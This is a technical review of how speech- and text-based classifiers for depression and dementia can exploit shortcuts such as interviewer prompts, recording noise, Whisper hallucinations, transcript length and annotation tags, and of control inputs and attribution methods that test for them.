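DAIC-WOZ comes with manual transcripts of both speakers. For ANDROIDS and E-DAIC, the team took the times at which the participant was speaking, treated the rest of each recording as the interviewer's, and transcribed it with a program based on Whisper. This "interviewer" audio can include silence, background noise and stray words from the participant. In one E-DAIC excerpt in the paper, the interviewer's lines include "Thanks for watching!", which the interviewer probably did not say. In another, the participant's lines include "why did you stop", which was almost certainly the interviewer's question about therapy.

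Whisper is known to invent text when nobody is speaking. *Mitigating Scoring Errors and Compensating for Nonverbal Subtests in Speech-Based Dementia Assessment* (Braun, Witzl and colleagues, 2026) reports that it made 123 errors for every 100 words patients said during a counting task. The figure can exceed 100 because inserted words count as errors, and many people paused for a long time while counting.

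If depressed people pause for longer before they answer, the interviewer's audio will contain more silence, and its transcript more invented text. An "interviewer-only" model could then use this text to detect the patients' pauses, which may be a real marker of depression. Differences in background noise between recordings of patients and controls could give the model a similar cue, but that cue would be an artefact. Both possibilities are most serious for ANDROIDS, where the interviewers were told to speak as little as possible.

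Watawana and colleagues acknowledge that errors in transcription and in separating the speakers may account for part of the difference. This makes the most striking score, 0.98, one of the hardest to interpret. The best evidence that models exploit the script itself is still Burdisso and colleagues' comparison of the two halves of the interview, because it used manual transcripts. Manual transcripts of the ANDROIDS interviewers would help show how much of the difference comes from such errors. An easier check would be to delete every interviewer turn that doesn't contain a recognisable question and retrain the model.

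### Whether questions are useful context

Other researchers include the interviewer's words on purpose. They argue, according to Burdisso and colleagues, that the questions provide context that helps a model pick out the important parts of the answers. This is reasonable, because the meaning of "No, absolutely not" depends on whether the question was "Do you still go to therapy?" or "Do you have trouble sleeping?"

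Models that use both speakers' words have also tended to score higher. In Burdisso and colleagues' survey of earlier text-only work on DAIC-WOZ, F1 ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 for these models and from 0.60 to 0.84 for those that used only the participant's words. But a model can reach 0.84 or more from the words of the interviewer, Ellie, alone, so a higher score isn't evidence that it makes better use of the participant's answers.

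A fairer test would remove all the follow-ups and keep only the questions that every participant gets, along with the answers. If adding these questions still improved the predictions, context would be the likely reason. Burdisso and colleagues' combined model can't test this, because each of its networks reads only one speaker and neither processes a question together with its answer.

A good clinician's choice of follow-up question may itself be evidence, since it reflects a judgement about the patient. That would justify including the questions in a tool that reviews clinicians' interviews, but it is a poor reason to include them in a screening tool, which is supposed to work before a clinician has formed an opinion.

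Leaving out the interviewer's words also doesn't fully remove the shortcut. A participant in E-DAIC says "therapy is useful", so a participant-only model can still learn who has had treatment. Watawana and colleagues found that such models draw on words from throughout the interview, and they take this as a sign of genuine linguistic cues. The finding does show that the models don't depend on a few questions, but those words could also reflect sex, age or life circumstances.

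### Examiners in the dementia recordings

Pérez-Toro, Bayerl and colleagues found a similar effect in dementia detection three years before the DAIC-WOZ paper. Their paper, *Influence of the Interviewer on the Automatic Assessment of Alzheimer’s Disease*, used the 166 training recordings of ADReSSo, in which patients and controls are matched by age and sex. Their best classifier was 86% accurate in cross-validation when it used both speakers, 83% when it used only the participant and 78% when it used only the examiner.

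A classifier that used the sound of the examiner's speech reached 78%, and one that used only the examiner's words reached 71%. Pérez-Toro and colleagues suggest that examiners instinctively adapt to people who have trouble communicating, and they found that the number and length of the examiners' turns differed significantly between the groups. They also warn that the acoustic result may partly reflect recording conditions, which researchers can check using the silent parts of recordings.

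The paper reports that eight recordings had no labelled examiner speech, but its percentages fit a test on all 87 patients and only 66 of the 79 controls. If all 13 missing recordings came from controls, the presence of labelled examiner speech would itself be a clue to the diagnosis.

Lima and colleagues kept the examiner's words in their classifier's input after checking that including them barely changed the features. That check couldn't show whether the small changes helped predict the diagnosis.

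*Is There Anything Else?* (2025) compared examiners in two collections of Cookie Theft descriptions, Pitt and the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study. In Pitt, patients and controls both averaged about 13.5 turns, but examiners averaged 6.1 turns with patients and 3.2 with controls. They asked some version of "anything else?" 18 times in 214 patient transcripts and 10 times in 182 control transcripts. In the Wisconsin study, examiners averaged less than one turn with either group.

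Extra prompting can change the measures that researchers use as signs of dementia. One is the type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as people talk for longer, because common words such as "the" recur. In the paper's model of the Pitt data, this ratio and pronoun use were each linked to dementia in a way that depended on how much the examiner spoke. For people who used few pronouns, the predicted probability of dementia rose from about 0.1 to 0.8 as the examiner took more turns.

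As the paper notes, its results don't establish that prompting caused these differences. The Pitt examiners spoke more to people with lower Mini-Mental State scores, so the amount of prompting is partly a result of the disease. Holding prompting constant could remove some of the disease's effect on speech, as adjusting for cognition might in depressed older people.

The Pitt model also failed in Wisconsin. Only 13% of the people it flagged there were labeled as having dementia, the same share as in the whole Wisconsin sample. Differences between examiners may have contributed, but the labels also differed. The Wisconsin labels were based on how many items people could name in a category, not on a clinical diagnosis.

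### Tasks that only patients did

The Pitt corpus contains a much simpler leak. Its word fluency and story recall recordings come only from the dementia group, and according to TalkBank, so do its sentence construction recordings.

In one of the recall stories, which the controls never heard, a man called George takes his granddaughter Melanie to see his childhood home. If researchers pooled all four tasks, "Melanie" would predict dementia almost perfectly, and "grandfather" would look like a strong sign of it. A researcher who found "grandfather" high on a list of predictive words might wrongly conclude that people with dementia dwell on their families, when they were repeating the story.

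Karlekar and colleagues probably had a similar problem. Their best network classified 91.1% of utterances correctly, and to find out what it had learned, they grouped the utterances that activated similar parts of it. One group contained "Did I say facts?" and "Did I say elephant?", which they interpreted as repeated requests for clarification, a known feature of Alzheimer's speech. But in the fluency task, people name animals and words beginning with F. A healthy person might ask the same questions during that task, and the network had no examples of healthy people doing it.

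The remedy is to use only the task that both groups did. *Augmenting BERT Carefully with Underrepresented Linguistic Features* (2020) largely follows Karlekar and colleagues' procedure but restricts the data to 473 picture descriptions for this reason. Datasets built only from Cookie Theft recordings, such as ADReSS, don't have this problem.

### When picture words are evidence

Even when everyone describes the same picture, a classifier will often rely on words such as "sink" and "stool". Some of these words are legitimate evidence. *Reformulating NLP tasks to Capture Longitudinal Manifestation of Language Disorders* (2023) gives an example of a full description, which includes details such as the overflowing water and the stool about to tip over. Someone who leaves out the water may have missed it, not understood that it was a problem, or been unable to find the words.

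Fromm, Dalton and colleagues (2024) counted how many of the words people typically use for this picture appeared in each description. The group with probable Alzheimer's disease used significantly fewer of them.

Most of the evidence comes from what speakers leave out. If 90% of healthy people and 60% of patients mention the overflowing water, a patient is four times as likely as a healthy person to leave it out (40% compared with 10%), while a healthy person is only 1.5 times as likely as a patient to mention it. A classifier that treats the absence of "overflowing" as a sign of dementia is using a marker of the disease, as long as both groups had the same chance to mention it.

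Patients and controls may not have had the same chance to describe everything in the picture. Suppose 40% of patients and 10% of controls leave out the water. If examiners ask only the patients whether they see anything else, and half of those who left out the water then mention it, the patients' rate falls to 20%. Patients are then only twice as likely as controls to omit the water, instead of four times as likely, so the omission is a weaker marker of dementia. If an examiner asks "What about the sink?" and the transcript includes both speakers, a classifier could even learn to treat the word "sink" as a sign of dementia.

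Vocabulary can also be a proxy for dialect. A classifier trained on Americans might count a British speaker as having omitted the faucet because they said "tap". Counting ideas instead of exact words would avoid this. The same measure could also be used with a different picture, such as one of a park, where a weight on the word "sink" would be of no use.

Length is another complication, because people who say more have more chances to mention everything. *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment* (Braun, Witzl and colleagues, 2025) reports a supplementary experiment that predicted dementia in ADReSS from only the age and word count of the patient or the interviewer. Accuracy reached 0.73, close to the 0.75 of the ADReSS organisers' transcript baseline. Dementia may really shorten descriptions, but a classifier that relies on length has learned much less about language than its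 score suggests.

### When a failed transcript looks like a poor performance

Automating a test that clinicians already score is one way to avoid guessing which words matter. The Syndrom-Kurz-Test, a German screening test for dementia, has nine short parts. Some measure attention by timing how long a person takes, up to 60 seconds, to name objects, read numbers or count symbols. Others measure memory by counting how many of 12 objects the person fails to recall. Two parts involve moving pieces by hand, so a program can score the other seven from speech.

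*Automated Evaluation of Standardized Dementia Screening Tests* (Braun, Förstel and colleagues, 2022) reports correlations of up to 0.98 between automatic and expert scores for 30 patients. The 2025 analysis covered 158 people from a memory clinic in Nuremberg, with the correlation calculated separately for different degrees of impairment. All 158 came from the same pool of patients, which reduces the risk that recruitment or interviewers differed between the groups.

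| | Manual transcripts | Whisper transcripts | Whisper and other software, after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No impairment (68 people) | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Mild impairment (44) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Dementia (46) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Everyone | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The automatic scores were least reliable for people without impairment, which is a serious weakness in a screening test. Braun and colleagues trace this to several causes. People with dementia recall fewer objects, so Whisper has fewer words to get wrong, and if someone recalls nothing, even a useless transcript leads to the correct score.

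If the program found no valid number or letter in the transcript of certain attention tasks, it treated the person as not having responded and recorded 60 seconds, the worst possible score. A failed transcript therefore gave the correct score for a patient who had used the full minute, but a score 40 seconds too long for a healthy person who had finished in 20 seconds.

Healthy people were also harder to transcribe in a task that requires reading out a sequence of letters such as "ABBABA" as fast as possible. Their quick, fluent reading caused Whisper to insert repeated letters that nobody had said. The correlation with the experts' scores was 0.18 for unimpaired people and 0.75 for people with dementia.

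Part of the difference between the groups is purely statistical. If a program's errors have standard deviation σₑ and are unrelated to the true scores, which have standard deviation σₓ, the correlation between the program's scores and the true ones is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

Unimpaired people tend to have similar scores, so their correlation would be lower even if the program were equally accurate for everyone. With errors of 5 seconds, for example, r is 0.95 in a group whose true scores vary by 15 seconds but only 0.71 in a group whose scores vary by 5. The similarity in their scores may be why the unimpaired group's correlation is lower with manual transcripts too. But switching to Whisper lowered the correlation by 0.19 in the unimpaired group and only 0.05 in the dementia group, so recognition errors probably did more harm in the unimpaired group. The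 average error size in each group would be a better measure than the correlation.

The fixes were specific to each task. For the letter task, the team used an older speech recogniser that accepted only the expected kinds of answer, and the correlation for unimpaired people rose from 0.18 to 0.91. For a task in which people pick out objects they have seen before, the team used a language model to remove objects that speakers mentioned only to reject, as in "There was no dog", but this helped little. The results are also somewhat better than real screening would produce, because the team chose the best way of preparing the audio for each group, and a screening program would not know a person's group.

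In the 2026 follow-up, Braun and colleagues trained a neural network to correct the scores using Whisper's internal representation of the recording. With the larger version of Whisper, the correlation for the counting task rose from 0.78 to 0.94. The network could also estimate the total score without the two manual parts, with a correlation of up to 0.95. But this gives up some of the advantage of a standard test, in which a count of recalled objects can only reflect recall. A network with access to the whole recording could also use how old the person sounds.

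### Scoring each answer by clinical rules

Kang and colleagues keep closer to the clinical rules. Their Cantonese system uses eight spoken tasks, including naming pictures, repeatedly subtracting seven and recalling a list of words after 10 and 30 minutes. For each task:

1. A language model reads the answer and identifies the parts that matter, such as which animals the person named.
2. Ordinary program code counts them and calculates the score.
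3. A second language model checks the result against the transcript and can send it back for correction up to three times.

Using separate code to count matters because the language model was bad at counting. On the 10-minute recall task, the system matched the human score for 94% of people when it used the counting code and for 28% when it didn't.

The study used 402 people, 334 for training and 68 for testing. A simple classifier trained on the item scores was 85.3% accurate, compared with 79.4% for the best classifier based on BERT, which read the transcripts directly. Both detected 18 of the 25 people in the test set who were labelled as at risk of Alzheimer's disease, but the item-score classifier produced three false alarms and the BERT classifier seven. Fixed clinical cut-offs, which required no training, were 82.4% accurate. The 95% interval for the 85.3% accuracy runs from about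 75% to 92%, so the ranking is uncertain.

This design prevents most of the shortcuts described so far, because everyone does the same tasks and mentioning a husband or a therapist can't affect a subtraction score. When the classifier flags someone, a clinician can see which answers led to the result. Delayed recall scores had the most influence, and poor delayed recall is a well-established early sign of Alzheimer's disease.

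The accuracy may still be partly circular, because professional assessors assigned the labels and the assessment sessions included the same tests that the system scores. If the assessors relied on those results, the classifier was partly reproducing their scoring rules, which were harder for BERT to infer from raw transcripts. A diagnosis based on brain scans or later decline would be a more independent standard.

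The system uses speech to test what people remember and can work out, so it also provides little evidence on the original question of whether dementia can be detected from how someone talks. All 402 transcripts were made by hand, so the results don't include the kind of speech recognition errors that distorted the Syndrom-Kurz-Test scores.

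## Testing a model without the patient's words

An interviewer-only model uses a control input, which is an input without the patient's language. Other control inputs include the silent parts of a recording and a list of the speakers' ages. If a model predicts the diagnosis well from such an input, something besides the patient's language reveals the diagnosis, and researchers need further evidence before they can credit the full model's score to language.

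A high score on a control input doesn't show how much of the full model's score depends on the same information. Suppose background noise alone gives the right diagnosis for 90% of speakers, words alone for 80%, and both together for 92%. Subtracting 90 from 92 would suggest that the words are nearly useless. To find out what the words contribute, researchers must remove the difference in noise between the diagnostic groups and test again.

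Input without the patient's words can still contain markers of disease, so a high score on it doesn't prove that the classifier relies on an artefact. *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025) reports that a dementia classifier's area under the ROC curve rose by 10–15% when its input included silence as well as speech. The paper's explanation is that silence often reflects hesitation and trouble finding words.

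A score near chance shows only that one classifier found nothing useful in one control input. Another classifier might find something, and the recordings could have a fault that doesn't appear in this input.

### Silence in the Pitt recordings

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, used silence as a control input. They took one Cookie Theft recording from each of 168 people with Alzheimer's disease and 99 controls in the Pitt corpus. They used the timestamps in the manual transcripts to separate the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and the silence. They then fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on up to 35 seconds of each kind of audio and tested it by five-fold cross-validation. For the silence test, they joined all the silent stretches of a recording so that the model couldn't measure individual pauses.

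They did the same with Mandarin descriptions of the picture. They also tested whole recordings and silence from ADReSS and ADReSSo, whose organisers had already reduced the background noise. The last column shows the accuracy of giving every speaker the more common diagnosis, calculated from the size of each group.

| | Whole recording | Participant's speech | Silence | Same answer for everyone |
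|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% | 63% |
| Pitt, noise removed | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% | 63% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% | 59% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | – | 56.7% | 50% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | – | 61.3% | 51% |

In the original Pitt recordings, silence predicted the diagnosis better than speech did. Patients' pauses can't explain this, because silence in ADReSS, which comes from the same corpus, was nearly useless for prediction. A classifier simpler than a large neural network, using standard acoustic measurements of the silence, was still 87.6% accurate on Pitt, but no more than 55.5% accurate on the Mandarin recordings.

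Liu and colleagues attribute the result to background noise and other recording conditions. They don't establish why these conditions differed between patients and controls, but using a different room or tape recorder for each group could explain the difference.

They also trained a model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It correctly diagnosed the participant in 83.1% of the Pitt recordings and 64.1% of the Mandarin ones. Unlike the interviewer-only text models, this model couldn't learn how interviewers talk to patients, so it probably relied on the sound of the recording. It is unclear from the paper whether the test excluded recordings used in training. If it included them, the model could have recognised individual recordings, and 83.1% would be too high.

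Noise removal lowered accuracy on the whole Pitt recordings by 15 percentage points but hardly changed the Mandarin results. This suggests the noise removal took out an artefact in the Pitt recordings without destroying much information about the disease. Earlier results from the original Pitt audio, such as the 94.2% accuracy the paper cites, may therefore depend heavily on noise.

After noise removal, classifying people from the silence in the Pitt recordings worked no better than giving everyone the same diagnosis. The speech may still contain noise that a test on silence would miss, because the software mutes a frequency band only when the sound in it falls below a threshold.

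The silent parts of ADReSSo's recordings may still help predict the diagnosis. With 235 recordings, the 95% interval for the 61.3% accuracy on ADReSSo is about 55% to 67%, above the 51% achieved by giving everyone the same diagnosis. Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, also predicted the diagnosis better than chance from the parts of ADReSSo without speech. The equivalent interval for ADReSS, 49% to 64%, includes chance.

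### Whether to remove the noise

Removing noise can also damage the speech. *Linguistic Features Extracted by GPT-4 Improve Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2024) reports that the noise removal in ADReSS left several recordings with little or no intelligible speech from the participant, so its researchers went back to the original Pitt audio.

Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) note in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* that Pitt is available in an original and a cleaned version, and that researchers often don't report which one they used. The team trained classifiers on both versions and on ADReSS and its successors, then tested them on the Lu corpus, a separate collection of 56 Cookie Theft recordings. The best result, a macro F1 of 0.74, came from training on the original Pitt recordings and testing on unprocessed Lu recordings. Cleaning both the training and test recordings with the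 same program worked better than cleaning only the training recordings, but worse than cleaning neither.

This is hard to reconcile with the silence experiment, because a classifier that relied on Pitt's background noise should have failed on recordings made elsewhere. One possible explanation is that Sun and colleagues froze their main pretrained speech model and trained only the parts that used its output. Their classifier scored about the same on both versions of Pitt, so it probably relied on the noise much less than the fully fine-tuned model did. The Lu corpus is also small. A score of 0.74 means about 42 correct answers out of 56, with a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 84%.

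Both studies are compatible with using noise removal as a test for recording artefacts rather than as a routine fix. If cleaning the recordings sharply lowers a classifier's score in one corpus but not in another, the first corpus probably has such an artefact.

### Five more datasets and a trivial baseline

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same problem in five other speech datasets. E-DAIC concerns depression, Neurovoz and MDVR-KCL concern Parkinson's disease, and TORGO concerns dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the classifiers had to predict where each recording was made.

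They trained classifiers on the first second of each recording, on the parts without speech, or on the whole recording. The first second contained no detectable speech in 84% of the depression interviews and 85% of the TORGO recordings. They trained on about 80% of the speakers and tested on the rest, using three sets of acoustic features. The table gives the range of weighted F1 across the three sets. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted by how common the class is.

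| | Speakers | First second | Silence | Whole recording | Silence, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-DAIC | 275 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.60–0.72 |
| TORGO | 15 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Neurovoz | 112 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.48–0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | 37 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.54–0.87 |
| UCLASS (recording site) | 128 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.68–0.85 | 0.61–0.66 |

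Jouaiti and Ma conclude that classifiers may be using information unrelated to the disorder, because classifiers given only silence often did as well as those given the whole recording. But equal scores are evidence of a shortcut only if both are higher than a model could get without using its input.

In E-DAIC, 209 of the 275 people are not depressed, a share p of 0.76. A model that labelled everyone "not depressed" would have a precision of p and a recall of 1 for that class, and an F1 of zero for the depressed class. Its weighted F1 would be

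$$p\times\frac{2p}{1+p} = 0.76\times\frac{1.52}{1.76}\approx 0.66$$

Several of the E-DAIC scores are at or below this baseline of 0.66, and the best is only 0.75. The baseline is also uncertain, because the test set had about 55 people and the paper doesn't give their diagnoses. If the researchers chose them at random, it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.79. The results therefore provide little evidence that silence reveals depression in E-DAIC. They suggest that these classifiers learned little about depression from any of the audio.

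Another oddity in the E-DAIC results is that the scores for the first second and the whole interview differ by no more than 0.01 in all six comparisons, three with the original audio and three after noise removal. A recording artefact present throughout each interview could produce this pattern, but so could a processing error that gave the classifier nearly the same audio both times.

The Neurovoz result is stronger. The dataset has 58 controls and 54 patients, so guessing at random would give a weighted F1 of about 0.5. Classifiers using only the silence scored 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as those using the whole recordings, and lost much of their advantage over chance after noise removal. This resembles the pattern in Pitt, although the test set had only about 22 people. For MDVR-KCL, classifiers using only the silence scored near 0.5, well below those using the whole recordings, as one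 would hope. TORGO's high scores are difficult to interpret because a fifth of its 15 speakers is only three people. A classifier that grouped the recordings by speaker and guessed each speaker's diagnosis at random would get all three right one time in eight.

Apart from TORGO, UCLASS had the highest score for silence, with an F1 of 0.89 for predicting the recording site. The paper doesn't give the number of recordings per site, so the trivial baseline is unknown, but removing noise lowered the score to 0.66. A classifier can, unsurprisingly, recognise a room from its background sound, but this becomes a shortcut to a diagnosis only if patients and controls were recorded in different places, as may have happened in Pitt.

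### When the groups have equally noisy recordings

Classifiers can be sensitive to noise even when patients' and controls' recordings are similarly noisy. Kopar and colleagues found no significant difference in noise between the two groups in ADReSSo. They then trained classifiers on features from pretrained speech models and added noise to the recordings without retraining the classifiers. In the most extreme case, the added noise changed 51% of the diagnoses, compared with 8% when they added reverberation.

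The experiment shows that similar noise levels in the two groups don't guarantee that a classifier will cope with noise. If a clinic later recorded its patients in a noisier room than its healthy volunteers, the errors could differ between the groups. The experiment doesn't show that the classifiers had used noise as a shortcut, because the loudest added noise was as loud as the speech and would have hidden some of the evidence of disease too. The 51% also came from a classifier that used the speech model's first layer, not the twelfth, which gave the best predictions.

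### How a recording fault reaches a transcript

Background noise can affect the input to a text-only model if Whisper transcribes the recording, because Whisper can invent text when there is no speech. A careful human transcriber will leave most of the noise out. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a finding that one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. The invented text included fillers, repeated acknowledgements and phrases typical of subtitles. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports that adding longer stretches of non-speech sound to a recording made invented text more likely.

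Pitt's recording artefact could therefore reach a text-only model if the recordings are transcribed automatically. A direct test would be to run the silent segments through Whisper and train a text classifier on the output. A score above chance would show that the diagnosis can be predicted from the invented text. Removing stretches without speech before transcription, as Braun and colleagues did with the Syndrom-Kurz-Test, should reduce the problem.

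Recognition errors can also come from the patient's speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites evidence that invented text is more common for people with speech impairments such as aphasia, especially when they make long pauses. According to *Detecting Dementia from Face-Related Features with Automated Computational Methods*, Weiner and colleagues found that the quality of an automatic transcript could indicate dementia by itself.

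In *How You Say It Matters*, Farzana, Deshpande and Parde (2022) ran Google's speech recogniser on ADReSS. For every 100 fluently spoken words, it made 53 errors for patients and 47 for controls. A BERT classifier was 84% accurate with manual transcripts and 67% accurate with automatic ones, so any help from the difference in error rates didn't make up for the damage to the transcripts.

With better recognisers, automatic transcripts can match manual ones. In *Beyond Manual Transcripts*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) made 36 automatic transcripts of each ADReSS recording, using 18 recognisers before and after further training. A BERT-based classifier was 81.7% accurate with manual transcripts. Seven of the 36 automatic versions did better, and the best reached 84.6%. The team suggests that recognition errors affect patients and controls differently, which provides extra clues. Compared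 with the manual transcripts, the automatic ones made patients appear to say fewer words, use shorter sentences and repeat themselves more.

The gain is weak evidence for this explanation, because it amounts to between one and two of the 48 test speakers and is the best of 36 attempts. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024) gives another reason faulty transcripts can work well. Words related to the picture were important for detecting Alzheimer's disease but made up only 9% of the recognition errors. Many of the rest were in common words such as "the".

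If transcription errors do help a classifier, they could come from unclear pronunciation caused by the disease or from recording patients in a noisier room than controls. Comparing error rates on the interviewer's speech between the two groups would help to distinguish these causes, since a bad recording should affect both speakers.

### What a better recogniser improves

*Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* (Samanta, 2026) compared two versions of Whisper on the 166 ADReSSo training recordings. The classifiers used the frequencies of single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Replacing the "base" version with the larger "small" version raised balanced accuracy from 0.735 to 0.785 for a support vector machine and from 0.749 to 0.776 for logistic regression.

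Both gains were statistically significant, but the test treated 25 overlapping divisions of the same people as independent, so it overstates the certainty. Samanta concludes that better transcripts preserve more of the signs of disease. The logistic regression suggests another possibility, because the words that counted towards Alzheimer's disease included "tell", "going", "picture" and "okay", along with the pairs "tell going" and "going picture".

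The paper interprets such words as signs of vagueness and hesitation. However, it describes no step that removes the examiner's speech. The software deleted common words before forming pairs, so "Tell me what's going on in this picture" would become "tell going picture", which contains both pairs. The instruction could count towards Alzheimer's disease if examiners repeated it more often to patients, or if it made up more of the transcript because patients mentioned fewer details. The larger version of Whisper may simply have transcribed the examiner more accurately.

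Patients may also have said some of these words themselves, for example in "I can't tell what's going on". Repeating the comparison without the examiner's turns would help settle the question. For now, the study is good evidence that the choice of recogniser can affect the score, but not that the improvement comes from the patients' language.

### Tags and transcript length

Manual transcripts avoid recognition errors but contain the transcriber's judgements. The Pitt and ADReSS transcripts use CHAT, a system of codes for features of speech such as repetitions and self-corrections. Farzana and colleagues counted 238 tagged repetitions and corrections for patients and 127 for controls in the ADReSS training set.

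Deleting the repeated and corrected words lowered the BERT classifier's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, or about six of the 108 speakers. The tags had already been removed from all the transcripts, so this experiment tests the patients' words. It supports treating repetition as a marker but doesn't show whether the tags introduce a shortcut.

*Dementia Insights* (2025) combines CHAT-annotated transcripts with plain text, so its classifier receives the transcriber's tags as input. If a transcriber knew the diagnosis and listened more carefully for repetitions in patients' speech, the tags would partly reveal the diagnosis. A second transcriber who didn't know the diagnoses could tag a sample of the recordings again, to check whether the tags still differ between the groups.

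Length remains a possible cue whatever the method of transcription, and it may have helped the classifier that Braun and colleagues gave only word count and age. Similar average lengths don't rule out this shortcut. In the ADReSS training set, patients averaged 13.9 utterances and controls 13.8, but the standard deviations were 9.5 and 5.2. If the counts followed normal distributions, labelling everyone with about 7 to 21 utterances as healthy and everyone else as ill would be right 64% of the time. A classifier whose predicted risk can only rise or only fall with length would miss this pattern, so a length control needs a more flexible classifier.

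The direction of the difference can also depend on which recordings are selected and how length is measured. In a larger set of Pitt recordings, Niemelä and colleagues report an average duration of 56 seconds for people with dementia and 47 seconds for controls. They left duration out of their classifiers' inputs.

### Control inputs for a text classifier

Four controls are easy to run on almost any text classifier. Each should split speakers the same way as the main experiment. "Chance" below means a balanced accuracy of 50% or an area under the ROC curve of 0.5. For plain accuracy or weighted F1, researchers should first calculate the score a classifier would get by giving everyone the more common diagnosis.

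| Control | What the classifier receives | Score to expect if nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded demographics | Age, sex and education, without the transcript | Chance if the groups match on all three; otherwise clearly below the language model |
| Length | Numbers of words and utterances | Near chance; if the disease changes how much people say, above chance but clearly below the language model |
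| Transcription tags | How often each tag occurs per 100 words, without the words | Chance for tags unrelated to the disease; for repetitions, possibly higher, but similar after tagging by someone who doesn't know the diagnoses |
| Shuffled labels | The full transcripts, with the diagnoses reassigned at random among the speakers | Chance on average over many shuffles |

The demographic control extends the age-only baseline to everything the researchers recorded about the speakers. If the length control scores nearly as well as the full model, researchers can match patients and controls by transcript length, as they would by age.

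Shuffling the labels checks the testing procedure rather than the data. It breaks the link between the diagnosis and everything else, so it can't detect shortcuts such as noise and tags. It can detect when the same speakers appear in both the training and test data, but only if all of a person's recordings get the same shuffled label.

Shuffling the labels can also show how much the score gained from trying many versions of a model. With 48 test speakers, half of them ill, a single guesser would usually get between 17 and 31 right. The best of 100 independent guessers would average about 33, or 68%. If researchers chose their model by its test score, they should repeat the whole search with shuffled labels, because the score to beat would then be 68% instead of 50%.

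## Testing what the model uses

A classifier can beat every control input and still rely partly on shortcuts, so researchers also examine the trained model. A probe tests whether the model's internal states contain a piece of information. An attribution method scores each word's contribution to the output. Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore words and measure how the output changes. Even when these tools identify a word the model uses, they can't establish whether the word is a marker of disease.

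### Information that a model holds but doesn't need

Glocker and colleagues used probes to recover patients' sex from an X-ray network that could not have learned to use it for diagnosis. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed something similar with text. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. A probe could still distinguish past from present in other sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, about the same as with networks trained on mixed tenses.

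Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. In networks that started from random embeddings, the probe's accuracy was only 60% to 63%. BERT's embeddings also distinguish "husband" from "wife" before any clinical training, so if a probe can detect the speaker's sex in a BERT classifier, that is weak evidence that the classifier uses it.

A model can encode the right answer without using it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe recovered the correct answer in 74% of cases where a language model had given a wrong one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a failed probe is ambiguous, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it. ShorT makes probes more informative by comparing their results with the inequality of errors across many models.

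### How Integrated Gradients assigns credit

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients, a common attribution method. It compares a text x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a text whose word embeddings are all zero. It moves from the baseline to the text in small steps, measures how sensitive the output F is to each word at each step, and averages the results:

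$$\text{credit}_i = (x_i - x_i')\times\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

The variable *a* goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual text. A real model represents each word as a list of hundreds of numbers, and the word's credit is the sum of the credits of those numbers. The credits of all the words add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline.

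Suppose a model uses only two words, "husband" (h) and "late" (l), each equal to 1 if the speaker says it and 0 if not. Its predicted probability of depression is

$$F = 0.5 - 0.2h + 0.4hl$$

A speaker who says neither word gets 0.5, "my husband" gets 0.3 and "my late husband" gets 0.7. To explain the 0.7, start from a baseline with neither word, so that h and l both equal a along the way:

$$\text{credit}_{\text{husband}} = \int_0^1(-0.2+0.4a)\,da = 0 \qquad \text{credit}_{\text{late}} = \int_0^1 0.4a\,da = 0.2$$

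The credits add up to 0.2, as they should. "Husband" gets no credit because it lowers the output by itself and raises it in combination with "late", and the two effects cancel. Yet deleting "husband" would lower the output from 0.7 to 0.5. A researcher who looked for shortcuts among the words with the most credit would miss "husband".

Two attribution methods can also give different results without either being wrong. SHAP, which Lima and colleagues used, is based on adding words in different orders and averaging each word's effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the approach behind SHAP splits it equally. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

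In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested whether attribution methods can find a shortcut that a model is known to use. They planted words that determined the label in some of the training texts, which were film reviews and online comments. BERT learned the shortcut, reaching at least 99.7% accuracy on test texts where only the planted words revealed the label. The team then calculated what share of each method's highest-scoring words were planted.

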